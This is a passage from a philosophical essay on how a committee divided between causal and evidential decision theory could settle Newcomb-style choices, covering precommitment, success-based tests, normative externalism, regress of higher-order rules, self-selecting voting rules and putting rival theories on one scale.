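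If they meet a day after the examination, the causal party again prefers two-boxing by one dose and refuses to sign. Its decision depends on when the predictor gathers her information, not on when she makes her forecast. If she will make the forecast next month from brain scans she took last year, signing today cannot affect it. If she has old scans but will also read the new policy, the causal party should sign if its signature raises the chance of a full box by more than ten percentage points, because each point is worth a tenth of a dose and the policy gives up one dose.

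The policy also has to be binding. When the boxes arrive, the causal party will see that it could save another person by breaking the agreement. If it is free to do so, the predictor will take that into account. The parties might have to let an outsider open the boxes for them. Both parties expect to benefit from this commitment, unlike one that a single side makes to gain an advantage in bargaining.

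Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes a similar case with copies instead of a predictor. A perfectly reliable being tells an agent that she will play a game tomorrow with 19 exact copies of herself, which it will make tonight. Each player who cooperates gives every other player $2,000, and each player who defects gets $5,000. If everyone cooperates, each player receives $38,000, and if everyone defects, each receives $5,000. She cares only about her own money. Tomorrow, CDT will favour defecting, because she will no longer be able to affect what the copies do. But the copies will inherit any commitment she makes before the copying, so tonight CDT favours committing to cooperate, which she can do using a self-hypnosis manual the being has left her.

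An agent who expects many such problems could make one general commitment to act, in any situation she later faces, as she would now have committed herself to act in it. This procedure is often called Son of CDT, because a CDT agent would choose it as her theory's successor. An agent who follows it one-boxes if the predictor examines her after she adopts it and two-boxes if the predictor examined her earlier, even if the two cases look identical when she reaches the boxes. Under CDT, only the effects of adopting a procedure count, as with any other act. Adopting one today can affect forecasts that depend on what she is like from now on, but not forecasts based on what she was like before.

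Suppose the committee adopts Son of CDT on 1 January and faces two Moral Newcomb problems in March. One predictor interviewed the members in December, and the other will interview them in February. Son of CDT recommends two-boxing in the December case and one-boxing in the February case. The evidential party agrees about the February case, but in the December case it still values one-boxing at 8.8 doses more than two-boxing. The parties therefore need another way to handle predictions that predate the policy, such as a vote or a trade.

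The policy also leaves out agents whose similarity to the committee arose before January. Oesterheld is mainly concerned with agents in distant parts of the universe who reason as we do. They are not copies of anyone who signed, and no commitment made here can affect them. If such agents raise the stakes for EDT as much as MacAskill and colleagues think, a policy that both parties sign in January could leave out most of what the evidential party cares about.

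The cut-off date may seem arbitrary, because a correlation that began in December is evidence just as much as one that began in February. The causal party can answer that the date separates what signing can affect from what it cannot, and that its theory is based on this distinction. That answer is consistent, but it relies on reasoning the evidential party already rejects.

The evidential party has its own cut-off, which comes when it learns what is in the boxes. The table shows which choice each theory favours in Transparent Newcomb for the case where both boxes are full, depending on when a party makes its commitment.

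| Time of commitment | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines the party | one box | one box | one box |
| After the examination, before anyone sees the boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |
| After seeing that both boxes are full | two boxes | two boxes | one box |

The counterfactual mugging problem, which Oesterheld also discusses, has the same pattern. A perfect predictor will toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, she will ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she will give the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains the agent nothing. An EDT agent would commit to paying at any time before learning the result. A CDT agent would do so only if the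 prediction will be based on what she is like after committing.

The panel of seven could therefore agree unanimously on one-boxing, with opaque or transparent boxes, if it signed a policy early enough. Parties who meet too late might consider adopting the policy they *would* have signed, which looks fair because everyone would have accepted it. But the causal party wanted to sign early only because its signature would influence the forecast, and a hypothetical signature has no influence. To treat the policy as binding, the causal party would have to decide as if from an earlier point of view, as an updateless agent does, and the parties disagree about whether to decide that way.

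### Comparing the results

Parties who have missed the chance to sign may look at past results instead. Two-boxers are traditionally asked, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and the results of the hundred one-boxing committees, which saved 990 people, seem to support that challenge. The causal party replies that those same committees could have saved 1,090 by taking both boxes, which raises the question of which comparison is the right one.

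In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) proposes using thought experiments to test decision theories much as a pharmacologist tests drugs. The theorist describes a problem, removes the effects of false beliefs and limited thinking power, chooses what to vary, and works out the average results. If the theorist varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxers do better by one dose. If the theorist instead varies the decision theory that the agents follow, and an accurate predictor examines each agent, those whose theory favours one-boxing do far better. Greene prefers to vary the theory, arguing that among agents with equal abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should be those who tend to do best.

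This approach does not always favour EDT. When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, EDT agents take both and usually find the larger one empty, so they tend to end up poorer than people who would leave the smaller box. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the agent's act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion, so she only loses the pleasure by refraining from smoking. The most successful theory in these cases agrees with FDT. In Death in Damascus, almost everyone dies whatever their theory, so Greene favours spending the last day in the more pleasant city. If travellers can pay a dollar to have their city chosen by a coin toss that Death cannot predict, half of those who pay survive, and a successful theory would recommend paying.

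Some readers take Lewis to reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Greene thinks he meant only that she rewards people for a predicted choice that happens to be irrational. Greene rejects the claim that she rewards irrationality itself, for the same reason as Yudkowsky and Soares. A prize for being an evidential decision theorist would be different, and Greene excludes such prizes from the tests. Greene thinks causal decision theorists, who judge acts by their effects, should accept that rational agents do worse in Newcomb's problem. They can accept this without giving up much, because they need to hold only that rational people make the best of the situation they are in, not that they always end up with more.

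In Gallow (2019), *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe meet on a game show and try to agree on a fair comparison. Both accept that long-run winnings say something about rationality. Erica thinks a comparison is fair if both players have the same options, beliefs and values, and each then makes the same choice over and over. Chloe thinks they must also have the same opportunities, which means that the closed box must be full equally often for both. For Moral Newcomb, the average number of doses in each round would be:

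| | Box full as often as for a regular one-boxer | Box full as often as for a regular two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Take both boxes | 10.9 | 1.1 |

Erica compares 9.9 with 1.1, while Chloe compares the two numbers in a single column, where taking both boxes is always better by one dose. They could agree on all four figures and still disagree about who chose well, because Erica's idea of a fair comparison is equivalent to EDT and Chloe's comes from CDT.

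Each also has an awkward case to explain. Erica's involves another contestant, Fred, who sees $100 in one clear cup and $10 in another, and leaves the $10. The show puts $100 in the first cup only for people it expects to leave the $10, so Fred ends up richer than Erica, whose first cup was empty. She says that he had different evidence, so he faced a different choice. She protects her theory by restricting which comparisons count as fair, much as Chloe does.

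Death in Damascus is a problem for Chloe's standard. With Khan's payoffs, someone who regularly stays gets 0.1 on average and would have got 8.9 by fleeing under the same conditions. Someone who regularly flees gets −0.9 on average and would have got 9.9 by staying. By Chloe's standard, both choices are irrational. In Gallow's dialogue, she gives up this standard and other familiar versions of CDT for a new version, which treats the wealth a person creates over the long run, rather than the wealth she ends up with, as the sign of rationality.

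The forum essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "does better" could mean. In one, a miracle makes the agent choose differently at the last moment. The forecast would not have allowed for the miracle, so the choice that CDT favours would turn out better. Another compares actual agents, and those who choose as EDT recommends do better. Others place the miracle earlier, when the agent's character forms, or concern what programmers should build. Each meaning involves a different imagined change to the world. The essay concludes that no decision theory is simply the best, which would be a reason to stop looking for a test, but the list is useful even to people who reject that conclusion.

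In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more generally that good performance gives little guidance about which norms of rationality to accept. They consider four things "good performance" might mean, and each has problems when applied to the committee's dispute.

- *Avoiding options that are certain to be worse.* Both parties try to do this, but they disagree about when the reasoning applies. The causal party thinks two-boxing is better whatever the closed box contains. The evidential party uses such arguments only when the act is no evidence about the contents.
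- *Learning to do well over many attempts.* This requires feedback on the outcomes that matter. The committee will see how many people it saved, but not how many it would have saved by choosing differently.
- *Doing what has worked before.* Past success is a guide only if the same mechanisms will operate again. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that a belief about those mechanisms needs support from something other than past success, or the justification never ends.
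- *Giving the intuitively right answers.* The parties' intuitions differ about the very cases that divide them. A participant in *Splitting Decision Theories* notes that the problems that test decision theories most severely tend to be ones where the right choice is not obvious.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people also need principles they accept for reasons other than performance, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. In the comments on *Winning isn't enough*, one commenter remarks that defining winning precisely would already settle which decision theory to accept. Another thinks winning is still a good guide in Newcomb's problem, because the way an agent chooses helps determine which situations she faces, and ordinary payoff tables leave this out. This fairly describes what an FDT agent cares about, but the causal party would say that the committee's situation already exists.

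A randomised trial could compare one-boxing with two-boxing in two ways. In the first, the predictor examines many committees and fills the boxes, and then a device she cannot foresee assigns each committee its act. Two-boxers save one more person on average than one-boxers. In the second, a device assigns each committee a binding policy *before* she examines it. One-boxers save 9.9 people on average and two-boxers save 1.1. The causal and evidential parties would correctly predict the results of both trials, so neither would learn anything from running them. They disagree about which trial resembles their own decision. The causal party chooses the first, because the boxes are already full or empty. The evidential party chooses the second, because its own choice is linked to the forecast and the first trial breaks that link.

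Greene's preferred experiment is a version of the second trial, since each agent already has her theory when the predictor examines her. The causal party can accept all the experiment's results, just as it would have signed the early policy, but it denies that these results settle what to do after the examination.

Evidence about the predictor would be neutral between the theories. If her record showed that she was right less than 55% of the time, two-boxing would have the higher expected value under EDT as well, and the committee could take both boxes without deciding which theory is correct.

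Reflective stability is a different kind of test, because it judges each theory by its own standards. A CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would rather switch to Son of CDT, and an EDT agent who expects transparent boxes would also rather switch. An FDT agent would keep her theory in both cases. But it seems just as reasonable to require that an agent never choose something she can see is worse. CDT and EDT agents meet this requirement in Transparent Newcomb by taking both full boxes, while an FDT agent leaves behind a dose she could have picked up. Each party will probably give more weight to the requirement that its own theory meets. The causal party can add that a theory may be correct even if people do better by following some other procedure. Many philosophers say the same of utilitarianism, since people who constantly calculate the consequences of their acts may do less good than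 people who don't.

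## The view that no rule stands above the theories

Some philosophers would tell the hospital committee to stop looking for a rule above its members' theories. They think doubt and disagreement about what one ought to do don't change what one ought to do. If CDT is correct, the committee should take both boxes, even if 99 of its 100 members accept EDT, and if EDT is correct, it should take only one box.

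### The case against a rule for doubt

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden developed this position mainly for moral uncertainty. In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Weatherson calls it normative externalism, the view that the most important norms bind an agent whether or not she accepts them or even has evidence for them.

Weatherson starts with two cases that seem to count against his view. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is nearly sure it holds sweetener, but it might hold arsenic. Martha wants a steak and is nearly sure that eating meat is permissible, but it might be seriously wrong. Each has a safe alternative. Weatherson agrees that Carla should take hers, but not that Martha should. Carla knows that her guests matter and is unsure what will happen to them, while Martha knows what will happen to the cow and is unsure how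 much it matters. If Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, her only motive for refusing the steak would be a desire to do the right thing, whatever that is. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling this motive a fetish. On this view, good people care about honesty, justice and the welfare of others, not about rightness as such. According to the philosopher Claire Field, Harman likewise denies that people deserve moral criticism for taking risks of this kind.

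Weatherson thinks prudence works the same way. In his example, Bruce would enjoy an evening of video games with friends more than a visit to an art gallery. Bruce gives a little credence to the theory that "higher" pleasures contribute more to a person's welfare, which the example assumes is false. Weatherson thinks Bruce is perfectly rational to ignore the theory and play games.

Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, argues that people need a theory of choice for uncertainty about non-normative facts, such as whether the pills they could give a friend with a headache are painkillers or rat poison. (MITE stands for maximising intertheoretic expectation, the moral counterpart of the weighted sum.) They need one because some of these facts are inaccessible even in principle, and ignorance of them is an excuse. Normative facts are accessible in principle, so Hedden sees no similar need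 for a theory of choice under normative doubt.

Hedden's argument applies fairly directly to decision theory. Learning what is in the boxes would not show which theory is correct, so if the committee can find out at all, it can do so by thinking. But specialists still disagree after half a century, and the committee has less time than that because patients are waiting.

The charge of fetishism is weaker here. An agent who hedges between CDT and EDT wants to save lives and is unsure how her choice bears on that aim, which is a more ordinary motive than wanting to be rational for its own sake. Weatherson could still reply that her uncertainty is not about the disease, the boxes or the predictor. Carla's caution protects her guests from a possible poison, but it is hard to name a comparable danger that hedging protects against.

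### When the doubt is about rationality

The usual reply is that "ought" has two meanings. What Martha *morally* ought to do may depend only on the moral truth, but what she *rationally* ought to do also depends on her doubts.

Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* supports this reply with a case from Podgorski. An agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a risky one with two equally likely outcomes. One moral theory values these outcomes at 1 and −2, and a rival theory values them at −2 and 1, so the risky option has an expected value of −0.5 under both. But the agent also knows that the first theory is true if and only if the first outcome will occur, so the risky option will be worth 1 whichever theory is true. If her moral doubts make no difference to what she ought to do, she has to choose the safe option, even though she is certain, correctly, that it is worse. Tarsney considers this case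 nearly decisive against the sceptics.

The reply needs two standards, one moral and one rational. Weatherson shows the problem with having only one. Suppose it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely not wrong. Someone who accepts this principle and knows she is unsure about the first option can infer that it *is* wrong, so she can no longer be unsure. Ted Lockhart's version avoids this problem because under it the risky choice is irrational rather than wrong.

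Decision theories are already accounts of which choices are irrational, so a rule for handling doubt about them can lead to a contradiction if it uses "irrational" in the same sense. In Almost Equal Amounts, one-boxing is irrational under CDT but permissible under EDT, and two-boxing is permissible under both. Suppose it were irrational to choose an option that might be irrational when another was certainly permissible. An agent who was 90% confident in EDT could then infer that one-boxing was certainly irrational, which contradicts her 90% confidence that it was permissible.

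Defenders of hedging can answer that the contradiction disappears if we distinguish two levels of rationality. CDT and EDT are rival accounts of what is rational at the first level, while a metadecision theory is an account of what is rational at the second, given doubts about the first. But moral philosophers who needed a second standard already had a notion of rationality to use, whereas decision theorists have to argue that a second kind of rationality exists and explain why they don't need a third.

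Tarsney does not try to extend his reply to decision theory. On his view, a rational agent responds appropriately to her beliefs about objective reasons, meaning considerations that really count for or against an option. Beliefs about what rationality requires are not of this kind, so he concludes that what an agent rationally ought to do can depend on her moral beliefs but not on her beliefs about rationality. If he is right, an agent's confidence in CDT makes no difference to whether she should two-box, and his defence of hedging in ethics does not answer the sceptics about hedging between decision theories.

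Tarsney's own principle may not be neutral between the theories either. In its weakest form, the *enkratic principle* requires an agent who is certain that she objectively ought to choose an option to choose it. Both parties on the committee are certain that, whatever the closed box contains, taking both boxes yields one more dose. If that settles what they objectively ought to do, the principle requires two-boxing, so the evidential party would have to deny that it does. The more general version, which requires the agent to maximise expected value, does not avoid the dispute, because the parties disagree about which probabilities to use.

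### Pluralists and anti-realists

Pluralists reject, at least in its simplest form, the sceptics' assumption that one theory is correct. In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) argues that no single quantity, such as causal or evidential expected value, makes a choice rational in every case.

Spencer's main examples are problems like the Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. He put all of it in B if he expected her to take A, all of it in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. The causal expected values of the boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and CDT never favours the envelope. Spencer finds it clear that she should take the envelope, as EDT recommends. But he also thinks an agent should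 take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he rejects both CDT and EDT as general accounts.

Spencer's explanation depends on which quantities can guide a choice. An agent can choose an option *because* it has the highest causal value only if she would still know this after settling on it. In Newcomb's problem she would, because two-boxing has the higher causal value whatever she expects to do. In the Frustrater, settling on box A makes her confident that A is empty, and B then looks better. Spencer therefore arranges quantities on a scale from causal value to evidential value. To calculate causal value, the agent holds fixed everything outside her control up to the moment of choice. For the quantities in between, she holds fixed only what happened up to some earlier time, and for evidential value she holds nothing fixed. Of the quantities that can guide her, she should use the one closest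 to the causal end. In the Frustrater, she calculates that quantity by holding fixed only what happened up to just before the prediction, and each box is then worth almost nothing.

This combines the theories but does not give the committee a compromise, because it requires two-boxing in Moral Newcomb. The evidential party also would not accept the argument for giving causal value priority. Spencer scores each quantity by the actual value an agent can expect from following it, using her present probabilities for the states. In a simulation of 15,000 random decision problems, causal value scored highest, and evidential value scored about 96% as much. But for the quantities he compares, the score is just the average causal value of the options they select, so no other quantity could have scored higher.

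Adam Bales proposes a more even-handed pluralism. In *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, he argues that it is indeterminate which choices are rationally permissible, and that CDT and EDT each correspond to one way of making "rational" precise. The word "tall" is similar, since some people are tall on any reasonable definition, while others are tall on only some definitions. In Moral Newcomb, leaving both boxes shut would be irrational in both precise senses, but there would be no determinate answer to whether the committee should take one box or two. The parties could then toss a coin without worrying that they might miss the correct answer. But both would first have to give up the belief that their own theory is uniquely correct.

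Anti-realists go further and deny that there is a correct theory, as the forum essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* does. If they are right, "do what the correct theory recommends" gives the committee no instruction. Weatherson says his position is compatible with some forms of anti-realism, because he can use "moral facts" in a thin sense that does not require facts independent of human attitudes. He is less sure that it fits with full moral realism. Anti-realism would make a joint rule more useful to the committee. If each theory expresses a commitment to a way of choosing, no discovery will show that either party is wrong, so they will have to settle the matter some other way.

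### Disagreement all the way up

A rule for handling doubt can itself be open to doubt. Weatherson illustrates this with an agent who is unsure about three moral theories, X, Y and Z. In the table, zero means the option is permissible and a negative value means it is not.

| Option | X (50% credence) | Y (10%) | Z (40%) | Chance it is permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
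| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

(Weatherson gives −2 for the last figure, but his numbers add up to −1.) Lockhart would tell her to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. Andrew Sepielli, another philosopher who defends hedging, would tell her to choose the one with the highest expected value, which is D. Unsure which of them is right, she decides to avoid any option that either rule ranks last. This leaves C, which neither rule recommends. She could doubt this third rule too. The fourth option, A, is in fact the right one, but she thinks it is horrible.

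Weatherson argues that every theory, at whatever level, eventually judges people by a standard that they may sincerely reject. He thinks this standard should therefore concern what is genuinely valuable, not a technical matter such as how to resolve uncertainty. A review of his later book, *Normative Externalism*, describes the same dilemma for his opponents. Telling people to follow whatever principles they happen to accept leads to radical subjectivism, while telling them to follow the principles their evidence supports imposes an external standard after all.

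Parties who disagree can get into the same regress even if neither has any doubt. Suppose that in Moral Newcomb the causal party proposes a coin toss and the evidential party proposes a weighted sum with equal weights, which would lead to one-boxing. They could toss a coin to choose between these two rules, which gives one-boxing a 75% chance (50% from choosing the weighted sum and 25% from the second toss). But the evidential party could object that they should choose the rule by a weighted sum too, which would select the weighted sum again because the evidential party has more doses at stake. If they toss a coin to settle this new dispute, the chance of one-boxing rises to 87.5%. The result therefore depends on the level at which they stop, and the causal party has a reason to stop early.

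Dietrich, who proposed the counting rule, gives three reasons why a group would gain little by electing a procedure instead.

The first is that everyone may accept the method of election without agreeing on the procedure it selects. That procedure may be only slightly more popular than many others, so most members may think that the group is deciding by the wrong one.

The second is that choosing a procedure is often harder than the original decision, because procedures are more complex than options and there are more of them. A committee of seven choosing between two options can vote in 128 ways. A voting procedure assigns a result to each, so there are 2^128 possible procedures, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion. The committee would discuss only a few of them, but Dietrich sees little reason to expect people who disagree about procedures to agree on how to choose one.

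The third is that a group could keep looking for agreement at higher and higher levels, but the same two objections would apply at each.

### Ways to stop the regress

In 2014, Sepielli suggested two ways a single agent might escape. One is that the agent might rule out at least one option each time she steps back to a higher level. If ruled-out options stay out, she will eventually reach an answer, because she started with finitely many options. Sepielli presented this as a hope and did not prove it.

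The other suggestion distinguishes conscious doubt from the kind of doubt a person has about anything she would not bet her life on. Sepielli has the second kind of doubt about the strings on a guitar, but he can still play a chord without thinking, whereas on a banjo he feels lost. An agent might similarly act on a rule without consciously doubting it, even if she would admit on reflection that it could be wrong. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people manage to act, but not why they are entitled to. He concludes only that a leap of faith about a higher-level rule is less reckless than one about an ordinary moral rule.

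Tarsney argues from the regress that some norm must bind people who doubt it. He imagines an agent who can think for as long as she likes without losing anything by it, but has no special insight into normative truth. She has at least a little doubt at every level of the regress. If norms applied only to agents who had resolved their doubts about them, nothing would ever be rationally permissible for her. Since it must be possible for her to act rationally, at least one norm applies to her even though she doubts it.

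He adds a simpler argument from the possibility of error. Suppose rationality could require an act only of someone who was at least 50% confident that it was required. An agent who was 47% confident could then conclude with certainty that the act was not required, just by noticing her own uncertainty. That inference looks illegitimate, and the 50% condition would make beliefs about rationality almost impossible to get wrong.

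Tarsney stops the regress at the second level, with the enkratic principle, while the sceptics stop it at the first. Both accept a norm that binds people who reject it, so the regress does not by itself favour one stopping point over the other.

#### When the levels converge

The remaining reply is that the levels can go on forever and still lead to an answer. Tarsney credits the most promising version to Trammell (2021). It holds that if the theories at one level disagree about an option's value, the theories at the next level will place that value somewhere in between, so the range of disagreement narrows at each step.

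In an example adapted from Trammell's, a shipment will contain either 60 doses or none, with equal probability. An agent gives equal credence to two theories. Under the first, a prospect is worth its expected value. Under the second, which is more cautious, it is worth the average of its expected value and its worst possible value. At level 1, the shipment is worth 30 doses under the first theory and 15 under the second. At level 2, the agent applies both theories to her uncertainty between 30 and 15. The expected value is 22.5, and the cautious value is the average of 22.5 and 15, or 18.75. She then does the same with those two figures.

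| Level | Expected value theory | Cautious theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 18.75 |
| 3 | 20.63 | 19.69 |
| 4 | 20.16 | 19.92 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 |

The gap between the two values shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both values approach 20. If the alternative is 25 doses for certain, the theories disagree at level 1, but both favour the certain doses from level 2 onwards. If the alternative is exactly 20 doses, the theories disagree at every finite level, although the agent can prove from the whole series that the options are equally good. In that case she never rules out either option, so Sepielli's first hope fails even though the values converge.

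Trammell proves that the values must converge if four conditions hold at every level:

- The agent gives credence to only finitely many theories.
- Each theory gives an answer in every case.
- All the theories measure value on a common scale.
- Each theory is *compromising*: when the values at the level below differ, its own value lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.

Even then, convergence may require levels beyond all the finite ones. To get convergence through the finite levels alone, as in the table, Trammell also assumes that small changes in the values at one level cause only small changes at the next, and that the same theory is correct at every level.

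These conditions exclude some familiar rules, such as maxmin, which values an option only by its worst outcome. Suppose one option is 99% likely to save 10,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, and another saves one person for certain. An agent has 99% credence in expected value theory and 1% in maxmin, at every level. Maxmin always values the first option at zero, whatever value expected value theory gives it, so the option's expected value falls by 1% at each level. After 917 levels, it is worth less than saving one person. Trammell calls such theories "stubborn" and admits that they are infectious, since even a tiny credence in one can determine the result. If the agent also gives some credence to a stubborn optimistic rule, which values an option only by its best outcome, the range of values never narrows.

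The common scale also matters, because without it the favoured option can switch at every level without end. In an earlier example from MacAskill, an agent gives an 18/23 chance to a second option being better than a first by 1 unit, and a 5/23 chance to the first being better by 4. Her credence is 18/23 in expected value theory, which favours the first option by 2/23, and 5/23 in a theory based on square roots, which favours the second by 8/23. If only the relative sizes of these differences matter, this is the original problem with the two options swapped, and the next level swaps them back. Trammell blocks the example by fixing one scale for all the levels. This also rules out the square-root theory, because its verdicts depend on the unit of measurement.

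Tarsney objects that the conditions are too strong for a general solution. My Favourite Theory does not compromise, for example, and My Favourite Option does not seem to measure value on a scale. An ideal agent might also give credence to infinitely many theories at each level.

Trammell also assumes that acts do not affect how likely the states are. This excludes Newcomb's problem, but an unsure agent could still apply the theorem from the next level up, using the causal and evidential values as her starting figures. Suppose she has equal credence in CDT and EDT, thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty, and is torn between the same expected-value and cautious rules at every higher level. One-boxing is then worth 5 doses under CDT and 9.9 under EDT, and its value converges to about 6.6. Two-boxing is worth 6 under CDT and 1.1 under EDT, and its value converges to about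 2.7. She should therefore one-box, provided that a causal dose and an evidential dose are comparable.

### From one agent's doubts to a standing dispute

Most of these replies help parties less than they help a single agent. Trammell's levels narrow a range of values, but a party that is certain of its theory has no range to narrow. The causal party and the evidential party therefore each reach their own answer at once and keep it.

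The parties would converge again if they were willing to move towards each other. Suppose they negotiate the weight for evidential theory in a weighted sum. The evidential party proposes 90% and the causal party 10%. In each round, the evidential party gives up 30% of the remaining gap and the causal party gives up 10%. Their proposals converge on 30%, which is enough for one-boxing in Moral Newcomb. If the causal party refuses to move, they converge on its original 10%, which is just low enough for two-boxing. A stubborn party can therefore determine the outcome, as a stubborn theory can, but a party can also choose to be stubborn to get the result it prefers.

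Sepielli's suggestions apply only partly to agents who disagree. Both parties can rule out leaving the boxes shut, but each then wants to rule out the other's favourite option, and moving to a higher-order theory does not settle the disagreement. A committee can also follow a customary procedure that nobody is questioning. Most committees may work this way, but the custom stops helping once somebody objects.

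Tarsney's point does carry over to the committee. A rule can bind the committee only if it can bind members who reject it. But the parties could not identify such a rule just from knowing that it exists. Each could accept that the correct rule binds everyone and still believe that its own rule is the correct one.

The sceptics' advice has the same limitation. If the committee agrees to do what the correct theory recommends, the causal decision theorists will want to take both boxes and the evidential decision theorists will want to take one. Weatherson and the others could reply that they never meant to offer a procedure for groups. They claim that doubt about which theory is correct does not change what one ought to do, and a group can have reasons other than doubt to adopt a joint rule.

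Weatherson discusses a case from the philosopher D. Moller that suggests another basis for sharing the decision. Frank, the dean of a medical school, can pursue some research by plan A or plan B. Plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. It seems very bad for Frank to choose plan A just to avoid the paperwork. Weatherson offers several explanations that do not appeal to moral risk. One is that the head of an organisation has a duty to reflect its policies and viewpoints, not just his own opinion. On this account, Frank should listen to his committee because of his office, even if he has no doubts. The causal party could likewise owe the evidential party a share in the decision because they run the hospital together. Externalism about decision theory is compatible with that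 duty but does not determine how large the share should be.

### Rules that choose themselves

Another way to stop the regress is to look for a rule that selects itself. If the parties use a rule to decide which rule to use, and it selects itself, they need no higher rule. Economists have studied two versions of this idea for voting rules.

*Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray 2000) assumes that members care about a voting rule only for the option it will select, so they rank rules by ranking the results. A rule is *universally self-selective* if it picks itself over the rivals in any finite list, whatever the members' preferences.

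Plurality voting fails this test. Suppose that three members of a panel of seven prefer A to B and B to C, two prefer B to C and C to A, and two prefer C to B and B to A. Plurality voting selects A, with three first places. A rule that selects whichever option beats every other in one-to-one contests would select B, which beats A by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2. If the panel uses plurality voting to choose between these two rules, the four members who prefer B to A vote for the second rule, so plurality voting selects that rule over itself.

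Koray proves that this problem is general. A rule that treats all options alike and selects any option that everyone ranks first is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed member always gets her favourite option. Non-dictatorial rules can satisfy less demanding versions. For example, with only two options and an odd number of members, majority voting chooses itself, because each member votes for the rules that produce the result she wants. But this only repeats the vote on the boxes, so one causal and one evidential party would tie again.

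*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson 2004) considers members of a group who choose a voting rule before they know which proposals will come up. The rule sets how many votes a proposal needs to replace the status quo. Each member has some probability of favouring any given proposal and wants the rule under which she will most often get her way. A rule is *self-stable* if no alternative rule would get the number of votes that the existing rule requires for a change.

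This example applies their model to a committee of five. Three members each have a 50% chance of favouring any proposal, while the other two, who are more conservative, each have a 10% chance. The members' opinions on each proposal are independent.

| Votes needed for a change | Who would vote to replace the rule | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five, in favour of needing 2 | No |
| 2 | The two conservatives, in favour of needing 4 | No |
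| 3 | The other three, in favour of needing 2 | No |
| 4 | The other three, in favour of needing 2 | Yes, because they are one vote short |
| 5 | All five, in favour of needing 4 | No |

Simple majority voting is not self-stable here. Barberà and Jackson show that some groups have no self-stable rule if they use the same rule for ordinary business and for changing the rules. They also prove that a self-stable constitution always exists if the two rules can differ. For example, if changes to the rules need unanimity, the group only has to start with a rule that no alternative would improve on for everyone.

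Neither property makes a rule acceptable to those who reject it. In the example, three of the five members would replace the only self-stable rule if they could, but it survives because it gives them no power to do so. Koray's dictatorial rules choose themselves for much the same reason. If the hospital committee began with "always follow CDT" and required both parties' consent for any change, that rule would also survive as long as the causal party was satisfied with it.

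Two rival rules can also each be better than the other by their own calculations. In Moral Newcomb, suppose that a rule is worth whatever its answer is worth. A weighted sum that gives evidential theory a 50% weight leads to one-boxing, while one that gives it a 5% weight leads to two-boxing. Calculated with its own weights, each sum is worth more than the other. The evidential party would propose the first and the causal party the second, and both could truthfully say that their rule was the better one by its own standard.

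Checking whether a rule selects itself is more useful for finding faults in the rule than for justifying it. If the rule selects a rival, members who accept it have a reason, by the rule's own standard, to abandon it. Members who never accepted the rule learn nothing from the fact that it selects itself, because they have no reason to trust its choices.

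## Whether rival theories can be put on one scale

Unlike voting and Nash bargaining, the weighted sum needs a common scale for evidential and causal expected values. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty regard comparing the stakes of rival theories as one of their hardest problems. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the problem is much easier for CDT and EDT.

### One value function and two kinds of probability

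Suppose someone can push one person off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five, and is torn between a moral theory that counts consequences and one that forbids using people this way. Neither theory specifies how its stakes compare with the other's. By contrast, CDT and EDT both take the agent's values as given and disagree only about which probabilities to use when acting on them. For an act A and an outcome O, EDT uses P(O | A), while CDT uses P(A ⇒ O), the probability that O would happen if she did A. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving both theories the same value function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The two expected values then differ only when the two probabilities of some outcome differ, which is where one would expect the theories to disagree.

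If the values come from outside decision theory, the proposal is hard to dispute. The hospital committee wants to save lives, and a life counts the same under both theories.

If no outside source supplies the values, a theorist can try to recover them from the agent's preferences. A *representation theorem* proves that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected value with particular probabilities and values. MacAskill and colleagues use a general theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. It starts from conditional preferences, such as preferring a walk supposing it is sunny to reading indoors supposing it rains, and from conditional comparisons of likelihood. Joyce's conditions fix the agent's probabilities completely, and her values up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Further conditions on how she supposes things yield either EDT or CDT.

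Nobody whose choices follow one theory can also meet the other's conditions. But preferences under a single supposition are enough to fix the values, so MacAskill and colleagues choose a tautology, a statement true whatever happens. Supposing a tautology adds no information and changes nothing, so evidential and causal supposition agree, and both theories get the same value function. For example, an agent may be indifferent between five doses for certain and a fair coin toss for ten or none. If nobody has predicted her choice, both theories use the same probabilities, and under both, ten doses are worth twice as much to her as five.

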